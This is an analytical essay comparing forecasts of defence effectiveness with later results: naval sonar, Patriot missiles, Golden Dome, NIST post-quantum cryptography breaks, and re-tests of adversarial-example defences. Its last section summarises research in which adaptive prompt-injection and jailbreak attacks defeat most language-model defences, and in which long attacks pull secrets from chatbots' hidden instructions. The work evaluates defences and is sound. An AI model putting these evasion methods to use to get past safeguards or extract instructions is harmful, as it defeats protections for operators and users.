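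The strategic planners believed instead that ASDIC would allow warships to search wide areas of ocean, which Franklin blames on a weakness in how the Naval Staff was organised. They sent ships that might have been more useful as convoy escorts on largely fruitless patrols. The specialists and the planners were forecasting different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hunt succeeds 50% of the time once a ship is within ten miles of a reported submarine, but that a patrol gets that close to one only 4% of the time. The patrol then succeeds 2% of the time. Someone who forgets that the 50% applies only within ten miles of a reported submarine will overestimate the patrol's chances by a factor of 25, even though the specialists' estimate was accurate.

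On 17 September 1939 a U-boat sank the aircraft carrier HMS *Courageous* during a submarine-hunting patrol, and the navy withdrew its fleet carriers from that work. According to a later U.S. Naval Institute article, the lesson is that a navy should not base its doctrine on a single technical advance it has never tested in combat.

Franklin also rejects the claim that surfaced attacks surprised the navy. He argues that the navy knew about the threat but had no effective answer until it acquired radar. If he is right, the planners' confidence is harder to excuse, because people inside the navy knew about the weakness but this knowledge didn't reach those making the overall estimate. His account seems the stronger of the two on this point because, unlike the view that the whole navy was complacent, it explains why the specialists' statements sound so much more cautious than the ministers'.

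When the British government presented the naval budget for 1937, it told Parliament that the Royal Navy's anti-aircraft guns would make the fleet so unattractive a target that an enemy would think two or three times before attacking it. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*, and the U.S. Naval Institute attributes this loss directly to overconfidence in the guns. The case is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the minister's claim was about deterrence and didn't estimate how many aircraft the guns would shoot down, and two sinkings are little evidence of how the guns performed across the whole war.

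### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

The US Army first deployed Patriot in 1982 as an anti-aircraft missile. In the late 1980s engineers modified it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well, but when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 the Army had only a handful of the newest version, PAC-2. The Gulf War was the first war in which anyone used a ballistic missile defence in combat. Television viewers watched the explosions and heard officials describe Patriot's performance as nearly perfect.

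The well-known success rates for Patriot missiles in the Gulf War were estimated after the fighting, not forecast. The Army put the overall rate at 96% in March 1991, then lowered it to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) trace these revisions and the dispute behind them in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. They served on a panel that the American Physical Society appointed to examine the technical questions.

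Patriot crews fired at about 44 Iraqi missiles, about 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The Army's first claim therefore implied that about two missiles got past the defence, and its revisions raised that number to about 14 and then about 18. The Army's success rates count each missile as one engagement, however many interceptors the crew launched at it, so the success rate of a single interceptor could have been much lower.

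Iraq's missiles made Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War unusually hard to judge. They were Soviet Scuds that Iraqi engineers had altered to fly about 600 km, twice the normal range, by lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg. The altered missiles came down faster, were less stable, and typically broke apart on re-entering the atmosphere. Patriot crews then faced a warhead on a complicated path, followed by a stream of debris. A forecast that assumed an intact Scud on a smooth path would not have applied to these missiles.

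There was also very little data. The Army did not routinely run recording devices on its Patriot control units, apparently because it feared that they would cause malfunctions. Operators could print some information by pressing a button, but they did not do so routinely. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, by which time people had often filled in the craters and removed the wreckage.

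The Army's scorers treated a lack of ground damage as evidence that Patriot had succeeded. This probably inflated the success rate, because nobody had searched the country properly and a missile that left an undiscovered crater could be counted as intercepted. The second Army study also counted some engagements as successes because the scorers believed that Patriot had deflected the warhead or reduced its explosion. The basis for those judgments is not public.

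In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, examined the Patriot engagements in which the Army had most confidence, about 11 of the 44. It found strong evidence of a kill in about four, or 9% of all engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing debris after an interception. The evidence for the other seven, or 16%, was weaker, such as computer records that an interceptor had come close. Patriot's chief engineer said the missile's fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times its maximum effective distance from the target, and the system would still record a kill.

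The 9% is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though people sometimes quote it as Patriot's success rate. Patriot could have destroyed many other warheads without leaving proof. The GAO concluded that the data needed to determine the actual rate did not exist.

Israeli estimates were much lower. Moshe Arens and Dan Shomron, Israel's defence minister and military chief of staff during the war, said in 1993 that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. There were about 16 engagements there, so the success rate would be about 6% or less. Israel had collected wreckage quickly and systematically after each attack, so its officials had better ground evidence than the Americans had in Saudi Arabia. But Israel had not officially published its studies, and outsiders could not check them.

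### The argument over the television footage

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute with an article on damage in Israel. He found more damage on the ground after Patriot arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but he argued that the finding was inconsistent with a 96% success rate. Robert Stein, an engineer at Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, published a rebuttal. Three other physicists later analysed the damage in more detail and supported Postol.

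Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis then analysed film shot by television crews. An interceptor is invisible at night once its motor burns out, but its explosion appears as a bright fireball. In the first frame showing the fireball, they measured the distance from its centre to the Scud's warhead. They expressed this distance in "jumps", where one jump is the distance the warhead travelled between one frame and the next.

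The camera's angle makes distances along the Scud's path look shorter than they were. But the interceptors flew almost head-on at their targets, so the angle shortened both measurements by nearly the same proportion, and N stayed the same. The explosion could have happened at any moment since the previous frame, and the warhead could have moved up to one jump in that time, so the interceptor must have missed by at least N − 1 jumps.

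Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the interceptor exploded at least twice as far away as the Scud moved between video frames. At an altitude of 10 to 12 km, a Scud travelled at about 2 km per second, or about 70 metres between frames, so a clear miss was at least 140 metres. At 3 km, where the air had slowed the Scud, a clear miss was at least 66 metres. Patriot's warhead could destroy a target only within 5 to 10 metres.

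Postol and Lewis's method can rule out a hit but can't confirm one. If the fireball covered the warhead, they recorded a potential kill and did not estimate the distance.

Critics pointed out that nobody knew the exact position or settings of most of the cameras, and that the film's 30 frames a second was too slow to measure a miss of a few metres. They also noted that the fireballs looked 50 to 400 metres wide, much larger than they should have been, and that nobody had found a single explanation. Sullivan and colleagues agreed that the film could not give the true miss distance, but judged most of the technical objections unpersuasive because the clear misses were too large for these errors to matter. Some errors would have favoured Patriot. For example, if the fireball was in front of or behind the warhead from the camera's viewpoint, the film would show them overlapping and a miss would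 count as a potential kill.

Postol and Lewis's results directly contradicted the Army's. The film let them score only 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements, and it showed the fireball and the Scud together in only 15 to 17 of those. Reporters had often filmed from their hotel roofs, so the sample was not random. But the missing engagements alone can't account for the Army's figure of 59%, which requires about 26 successes. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every engagement that Postol and Lewis could not score, at least nine of the engagements they did score would also have to be successes.

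The panel did not analyse Patriot's performance itself, and the Army's scores for individual engagements remained classified, so outsiders could not compare the two sets of results case by case. The panel did conclude that the Army should have used the film. On the public evidence, the original figure of 96% is indefensible and 59% looks too high, though by how much depends on engagements for which the evidence no longer exists.

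This uncertainty is large enough to change whether almost any forecast looks accurate. A prewar forecast that Patriot would succeed in 70% of engagements would have seemed too pessimistic in March 1991 and almost exactly right two months later. By the Israeli officials' account, it would have been more than ten times too high.

### Homeland interceptors and Golden Dome

There is still no field outcome to compare with Aldridge's 2003 forecast of about 90% effectiveness for GMD. Like Grego, critics writing in War on the Rocks, a national security website, object to the scripted tests and simple decoys. They add that no test has involved several warheads or strikes on the system's own sensors, and they consider its ability to tell a warhead from a decoy still unproven.

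In 2020 the Navy's ship-based interceptor, the Standard Missile 3 Block IIA, hit a target resembling an intercontinental missile. Critics point out that the interceptor was designed for shorter-range missiles and that the test used a simple target under favourable conditions.

Combat has provided some evidence about defences against shorter-range missiles. The critics report that in the recent war in the Middle East, even firing several advanced interceptors at one medium-range missile did not guarantee a hit. A salvo should occasionally miss even if interceptors fail independently, so this alone does not refute the layering formula.

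The Trump administration originally proposed Golden Dome as a layered defence, on land, at sea and in space, against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons, aircraft and drones launched by any adversary from anywhere. The programme's leaders have since said that they will concentrate first on two narrower threats, a nuclear missile strike on American leaders and an attack by a country with a new and limited missile force. A forecast about the smaller system could prove correct even if the original plan fails, so anyone who later scores forecasts about Golden Dome will need to specify which version each one was about.

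A missile defence must be very reliable to stop even a small attack. The critics estimate that a limited strike by Russia or China could involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads in total, and an unauthorised launch from one Russian submarine about 100 warheads. If each interception is independent of the others, the defence needs a success rate of 98.9% per warhead to have an even chance of stopping all 60, and 99.3% to have the same chance against 100.

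Golden Dome's planners hope to avoid part of this problem by using interceptors in space to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release any warheads or decoys. A missile at this stage is large and its exhaust is easy to see. But a modern solid-fuelled missile burns for less than three minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by at launch. The government has awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 firms. It plans to hold flight demonstrations in 2027 and add the interceptors to the wider system by 2028.

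*Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that lawmakers and defence analysts complained at a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026 that they knew little about the programme's technology or capabilities. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated its cost at up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, rejects that estimate and says the system will stay within $185 billion. Cost matters to effectiveness because the number of interceptors depends on it. Senator Angus King inferred from the competing figures that protection for the whole country was "not in the cards".

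The critics in War on the Rocks see no prospect, for the foreseeable future, of a defence that could defeat a major Russian or Chinese attack. They also expect that over the next 15 years the existing ground-based system, even with planned improvements, will not reliably stop more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. They think upgrading and testing the shorter-range systems for homeland defence would take a decade or more. These forecasts could prove too pessimistic, especially those about development times, since engineers could finish early.

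The demonstrations in 2027 will probably not settle the larger disagreement. If an interceptor fails to reach its target in time, its builders can blame an early prototype, and if it hits, the critics can fairly answer that their doubts were about many missiles launched without warning. In a better test, an independent team would choose the launch time, the number of targets and the decoys, and keep those choices from the operators. Both sides would also need to write down beforehand what share of the targets they expect the defence to stop.

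## Encryption schemes followed for years after submission

Cryptographers already do much of what a fair test of missile defence would require. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants a new encryption standard, it often holds an open competition. Designers publish a complete description of each scheme and state how hard it should be to break. Other researchers then spend years attacking the entries and publish what they find. The list of entries is fixed at the start, so nobody can later leave out schemes that failed or schemes that held up. The attackers also know how each scheme works, so they can adapt their attacks to it.

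The best record comes from the competition that NIST opened in 2016 to find schemes that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography now in use. NIST accepted 69 submissions in 2017. Some were for encrypting messages or agreeing on a secret key, and others were for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, counted eight submissions that researchers had attacked by the end of 2017.

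### What counted as a break

NIST required every scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, the standard cipher AES with a 128-bit key. NIST estimated that trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations, since testing each key takes thousands of them.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted a submission as broken if, by 1 November 2023, its smallest parameter set was known to be easier to break than AES-128, the required minimum. A parameter set is one of the sizes in which designers offer a scheme, and the smallest is normally the fastest and the easiest to attack. The attack also had to defeat a security property that the designers had claimed. Bernstein excluded attacks that exploited faulty software or measured how long a program took to run.

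This definition covers very different failures. For 20 of the 33 schemes that Bernstein classed as broken, researchers had either demonstrated the attack or shown that it would be very fast. For example, they could forge WalnutDSA signatures in less than a second. For the other 13, he relied on estimates of the computation required. The attack on EMBLEM, for instance, would take up to 2¹³⁶ operations, which is 1/128 of the number needed to break AES-128 but still far more than anyone can perform.

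Uncertainty about how much computation an attack needs can also hide a break. Many of the submissions rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and researchers disagree about how to account for the huge memory that lattice attacks need. Bernstein roughly estimated that attacking the smallest version of NTRU, one of these lattice schemes, would take between 2¹¹⁸ and 2¹⁶⁶ operations. The AES-128 figure falls inside that range, so he classed NTRU as unbroken. He warned that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

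### How many schemes failed

| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken and selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken but passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The last row follows from the two above it. NIST selected 28 of the 48 unbroken schemes, which left 20. Ten of the 12 later breaks were among the 28, which left two among the 20.

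Attackers broke 21 schemes during the first round, which lasted a little over a year. They broke another 12 in the nearly five years that followed, a rate of about 6% of the surviving schemes per year. Surviving a round of public attack was therefore good evidence that a scheme was stronger than the average entry, but it was not enough for users who need the chance of failure to be far below 10%.

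The designers claimed a level of security but did not say how likely they were to be right, so nobody can calculate their calibration. On average, they were overconfident if they gave their schemes more than a 52% chance of remaining unbroken until November 2023. Most of them probably did, because few people would put months of work into a scheme they expected to fail. But some may have had modest hopes and entered the competition to get an idea tested.

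Bernstein tested the more demanding forecast that each scheme had a 90% chance of being secure. If schemes fail independently, this forecast makes the chance of 33 or more failures among 69 far below one in a trillion. The forecast also does badly for the 48 schemes that survived the first round, where the chance of 12 or more failures is about one in 450.

The schemes did not fail independently, however. One advance in attack methods broke four of NIST's 28 selections, because all four relied on the same kind of mathematics. Another attack broke two closely related schemes, and another group of researchers broke both schemes that NIST had passed over. The 12 later breaks therefore came from only seven lines of attack, which makes the record less informative than 48 independent trials would be. Still, seven successful lines of attack in five years are hard to reconcile with great confidence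 in the surviving schemes.

None of the 33 breaks used a quantum computer, although the purpose of the competition was resistance to quantum computers. Bernstein suggests that NIST's rules may have discouraged people from looking for quantum attacks. For almost all submissions, the best known attacks came closer to NIST's limit for ordinary computers than to its limit for quantum ones, so attackers had more to gain from working on attacks that use ordinary computers.

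### SIKE and Rainbow

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, relied on maps between elliptic curves. During the first round, one reviewer gave reasons to think that its designers had underestimated the computation needed to attack it, which would have made SIKE stronger than they claimed. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a fast attack, and Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found another. Castryck and Decru's attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break the version meant to match the security of AES-128. Researchers who built on this work later recovered a secret from a larger version in 11 seconds.

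SIKE's designers and reviewers had debated how many operations the known attacks would need, but a different kind of attack made those estimates irrelevant. Longer keys would not have made the scheme secure. A range around the estimated number of operations would have helped only if it had allowed for a method that nobody had yet thought of.

Rainbow, a signature scheme, also failed in 2022, more than four years after its designers submitted it. Ward Beullens showed that, for the version meant to be as hard to break as AES-128, a standard laptop could work out the secret key from the public key in 53 hours on average. NIST had selected both Rainbow and SIKE for the second round.

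### Why NIST's selections failed more often

The schemes NIST selected failed more than three times as often as those it passed over. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly.

This overstates the evidence. His calculation gives the joint chance of at least ten failures among the 28 selected schemes and no more than 12 among all 48. Given 12 failures spread at random across the 48, ten or more would fall among NIST's 28 about 4% of the time. Some of the 28 were also closely related, and NIST merged several of them for the second round. Counting each merged scheme once, 7 of the 24 selections (29%) failed. There were nine failures overall on that count, and at least seven would fall among NIST's selections by chance about 12% of the time.

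If the gap is real, one possible reason is that NIST prioritised speed over security and that faster schemes tend to be weaker. NIST described three of the 20 schemes it passed over as too inefficient, but Bernstein says it did not explain how it made the other 17 decisions. It may also have favoured schemes that looked strong only because nobody had found their flaws yet.

Another explanation is that researchers preferred to attack schemes that might become standards. One paper described an attack relevant to three similar signature schemes, but gave worked examples only for GeMSS, the one that NIST had selected. But some of the schemes that NIST passed over closely resembled ones it kept, so an attack on one would often have worked on the other. Researchers' preference probably accounts for part of the gap, but measuring its effect would require a record of how they spent their time. The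 comparison could easily reverse if attackers broke more of the 20 schemes that NIST passed over. Six more breaks there, and none among NIST's selections, would bring the failure rate to 40% for the schemes it passed over, compared with 36% for its selections.

NIST's selection did not visibly reduce the risk of choosing a broken scheme. More than a third of the 28 original submissions that NIST selected have known breaks.

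Bernstein has a stake in this argument. He helped design SPHINCS+, one of the schemes NIST selected, and he has long criticised the agency and sought its internal documents under freedom of information law. He also helped break four of the 33 schemes. But he names the attack on every scheme he counts as broken, and he checked his first-round list against someone else's and explained each difference. His counts therefore deserve more confidence than his explanation of NIST's choices.

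### NIST's later signature candidates

NIST called for additional signature schemes in 2022. Fourteen candidates reached the second round, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May 2026 that nine would continue. According to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*, NIST dropped the other five over performance or security. Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) notes that NIST kept three related schemes, UOV, MAYO and SNOVA, despite recent attacks on them.

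One of the nine, HAWK, lasted less than three months. Its security depended on the difficulty of recognising a simple lattice in disguise. In 2024 researchers found a symmetry of the lattice that violated HAWK's original security assumption, and its designers amended the assumption to exclude that symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), the second of whom helped design HAWK, then proved that anyone who knew another such symmetry could break HAWK much faster. They nevertheless presented their work as grounds for confidence in the amended assumption.

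Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a usable symmetry in HAWK, which had already been through two rounds of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing charges, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

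*Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that the attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is below the AES-128 figure, so HAWK would count as broken under Bernstein's definition, although nobody could carry out that many operations. The attack did recover a key within hours from HAWK-256, a weakened version the designers had published as a challenge. HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys, but small keys and high speed were the main reasons to choose it.

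*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack combined known techniques and needed no new mathematics. A scheme's record of resisting attack depends on how much effort people have put into attacking it. If AI makes that work much easier, two years without a break will be weaker evidence that a scheme will hold than if it had already faced such tools. In 2026, researchers also broke five designs in a Chinese competition on the second day, according to Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026).

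ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main standards from NIST's original competition, have not been broken so far. They are based on Kyber and Dilithium, lattice schemes that Bernstein listed as selected and unbroken. In November 2026 Anthropic gave cryptographers a new quantum method for attacking the family of lattices that both standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, says that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. But the group expects improvements soon, and it advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics.

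### AES, a forecast that has held

NIST adopted AES in 2001 after an earlier competition, in effect predicting that nobody would find a practical attack on the cipher. AES has probably received more scrutiny than any other cipher, and in 25 years nobody has published such an attack, though someone could have found one and kept it secret.

AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer. The best of these attacks reach seven rounds, which leaves three more as a margin of safety. Anthropic's model made the seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations. It also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages per second.

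The reputation of AES may discourage attacks. In Anthropic's first runs, the model's output repeatedly described the cipher as too hard to attack, and the improvement came only after a researcher told the model several times to keep looking for something new.

AES differs from the 69 submissions partly because it is a different kind of scheme. In AES, the sender and the receiver share a key, so its designers could make the scrambling as messy as they liked. The submissions are public-key schemes, which have to be easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret. This takes a neat mathematical structure, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* argues that people have not studied the few known structures enough to be certain that no good attacks remain. AES and the 69 submissions are therefore each a poor reference class for a new scheme of the other kind.

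A narrower forecast about AES did fail. During the competition, experts judged that table lookups, a common way of programming such ciphers, would not reveal the key through the time they took. Attackers have since recovered AES keys by measuring those times. Bernstein's definition of a break would exclude this failure because the flaw is in the software, not the cipher, but a stolen key does the user just as much harm.

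## Published machine-learning defences tested again by other researchers

Machine-learning researchers also attack one another's defences, although nobody fixes a list of entries beforehand. One team tests its own defence and publishes the success rate. Months or years later, a second team tests it again with attacks adapted to it. The gap between the two results indicates how inaccurate the first would have been as a forecast.

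Inventors seldom say how well they expect a defence to do against future attackers, unlike forecasters who predict scores on a robustness benchmark. Their published results are therefore only implicit forecasts, which are weaker evidence of overconfidence than explicit ones. But some of their claims go well beyond the attacks they tried. For example, inventors of defences for image classifiers often claim a specific accuracy against any attacker who alters the image by no more than a stated amount, even one who knows exactly how the defence works.

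The second result comes from a laboratory, not the field. It also can't show that an inventor was too pessimistic, because a defence is only as robust as the best known attack allows, so a new attack can lower its measured success rate but never raise it. Even well-calibrated inventors would see their figures fall in some re-tests and rise in none. The direction of the change is therefore poor evidence about their judgment. The size of the falls and the number of defences affected are better evidence.

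### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is slight and can be too small for a person to notice. Early attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly mostly failed, so researchers turned to detectors that would reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

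Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Many of the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, for example, caught 99% of the altered images from simple attacks. Against a stronger general-purpose attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could build caught 81% and rejected 28% of unaltered images.

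Attackers who knew about the detector in use could evade all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave slight protection, and two helped only on simple images. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew its design succeeded every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without the detector. Another detector worked on a standard collection of handwritten digits because the edges of those images are nearly always blank. It could not distinguish altered colour photographs from ordinary ones, and a test on a second set of images would have revealed this.

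Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences accepted by a leading conference in 2018 that were claimed to resist fully informed attackers but had no mathematical proof. One of the nine was a detection method that its inventors did not intend as a defence. Seven of them stopped standard attacks from finding a model's mistakes but did not remove those mistakes. An inventor whose test attack fails for this reason can easily conclude that no attack would work. Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

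Two of the teams that designed these defences came close to making an explicit forecast. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers considered a stronger attack that would allow for many more of the random variations, and called it "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and the classifier's accuracy on altered images fell from 32.8% to zero. The designers of PixelDefend, which tries to clean up an image before classifying it, dismissed an attack on the complete system as impractical. That attack reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

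Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one.

An inventor's own adaptive test is not enough to show that a defence works. Many inventors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had stopped their attacks too soon. One team ran its attacks for 20 to 40 steps, whereas Tramèr and colleagues began with 400. The researchers who repeated the tests found the weaknesses with existing techniques, so the inventors could have found them too.

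The table shows the share of altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Both figures in a row were measured under the same limit on how much the attacker may alter the image, but the limits and the images differ between rows.

| Defence | Published | Re-measured | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
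| Input transformations, strongest version | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

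The nearly 40% accuracy reported for the error-correcting defence should have looked suspicious from the start, because the attacker was allowed to change every pixel by half of its full range. Changes that large can turn any picture plain grey, so a working attack should leave the classifier almost no information to use. The defence's inventors cited the results as evidence of robustness, while Tramèr and colleagues took them as a sign that the test attack was failing.

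Another team claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker changed up to 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a digit differently. In the re-test, the median successful attack changed about 15 pixels, the same number as for a classifier with no defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved on to language models largely went back to static tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce content its developer forbids. The inventors had mostly tested their defences with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks on small budgets. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of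 the twelve.

Training a model to resist known attacks gave little protection against new ones. MetaSecAlign is a model trained this way, and its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded in a static test of a simulated office agent. In the re-test, the attacker achieved 96% of its goals against MetaSecAlign and all of its goals against Circuit Breakers, which uses similar training to resist jailbreaks.

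Nasr and colleagues tested seven other defences by running static and adaptive attacks on the same simulated agent, and measured how the agent did with no defence. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The other four are filters that flag suspicious text.

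The table gives results for two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Attack success is the share of about 80 attack goals that were reached. The adaptive attacker could query the agent up to 800 times per goal. The last two columns show the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini | Tasks completed, GPT-5 Mini |
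|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% | 66% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. Anyone who tested a defence using only that model and that attack would have recorded a perfect score and might have credited the defence. A near-zero attack success rate is little evidence that a defence works unless the testers also report the rate for the same model without it.

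The comparison also shows that a defence can reduce successful attacks even if many still succeed. Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without making the agent worse at its ordinary tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defences add no robustness. A difference of 28 percentage points over 80 goals is unlikely to be due to chance, though the results of their automated attack varied considerably between runs, and they expect an attack with a larger budget to defeat GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard reduced the rate against Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%, so some of the protection may have come from the agent doing less.

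### Tests of web agents and chatbots in 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that browse the web, using 360 attack pages based on ten real websites. It covered ten defence configurations for agents that see only a screenshot and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attackers knew how each defence worked, though not its internal settings, and had up to ten rounds to improve each page. On average, their attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time against the screenshot-only configurations and 91.99% of the time against the others.

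Earlier evaluations of these defences had mostly used fixed attacks, prepared without knowledge of the defence, and pages on which the harmful request was obvious. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence, but they also used ordinary-looking requests and kept the harmful destination out of the screenshot. The difference from earlier published rates therefore can't be attributed to adaptation alone.

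A defence can also look better in a short test than in a long one. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's hidden instructions and attacked nine configurations, one of them with no defence. They built the defences themselves, so there was no earlier claim to check, but they compared short tests with long ones. One defence places security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. In 25 rounds of ten attacks, 0.4% of attacks produced a leak, and the worst leak contained a fragment of the instructions but no secret. By round 277 the rate was 3.8%, and the worst leak revealed almost everything.

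The five single defences that failed in the long tests had only minor leaks for between 39 and 277 rounds, then the attacker obtained nearly everything in a single round. A safety case that extrapolated from the first 25 rounds would not have predicted these failures.

Jain, Hartmann and Li found a smaller gap in *Adaptive Adversaries*, which tested how well language models defended themselves in 21 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could learn from earlier replies. Having more attempts could by itself account for much of that increase. An attacker with a constant 1% chance of success in each round would succeed within 15 rounds about 14% of the time.

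The averages also hid large differences. On average, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60% for Opus 4.6 and 7% for GPT-5.4. A forecast based on either average could be badly wrong for a particular use.

### Objections to the re-tests

Re-testers may pick defences they expect to break, but this can't explain much of the record for image defences. Athalye and colleagues tested every defence that met their rule, and Carlini and Wagner tested those in the first papers published on detection. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, but they settled the list before they knew the results and reported all thirteen. Re-testers are also not always hostile outsiders. One of Nasr's co-authors had helped to invent StruQ, one of the twelve defences they broke.

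Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees from their re-tests. Nasr and colleagues excluded a type of defence in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because attacks on it were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Five of these researchers had helped to design CaMeL, a defence of this type. Nasr and colleagues argue that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful, but their finding that all twelve defences they tested failed does not extend to defences whose design rules out an attack.

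The failures are also not fully independent evidence. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied had the same kind of flaw, and Carlini took part in all four studies from 2017 to 2025. But Zhang and colleagues cite a separate team that got past all eight of the prompt-injection defences it tested.

Most successful attacks needed far fewer than the 800 queries allowed per goal. Against Gemini, the median was 13 queries with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defence and between 38 and 110 with one. These medians exclude goals that the attacker never reached. In practice, even a few dozen suspicious messages might get an attacker noticed, and the attackers in this test could see the filters' confidence scores, which a real service might hide. The number of queries matters less for image classifiers, because an attacker who has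 a copy of the classifier can practise on it in private.

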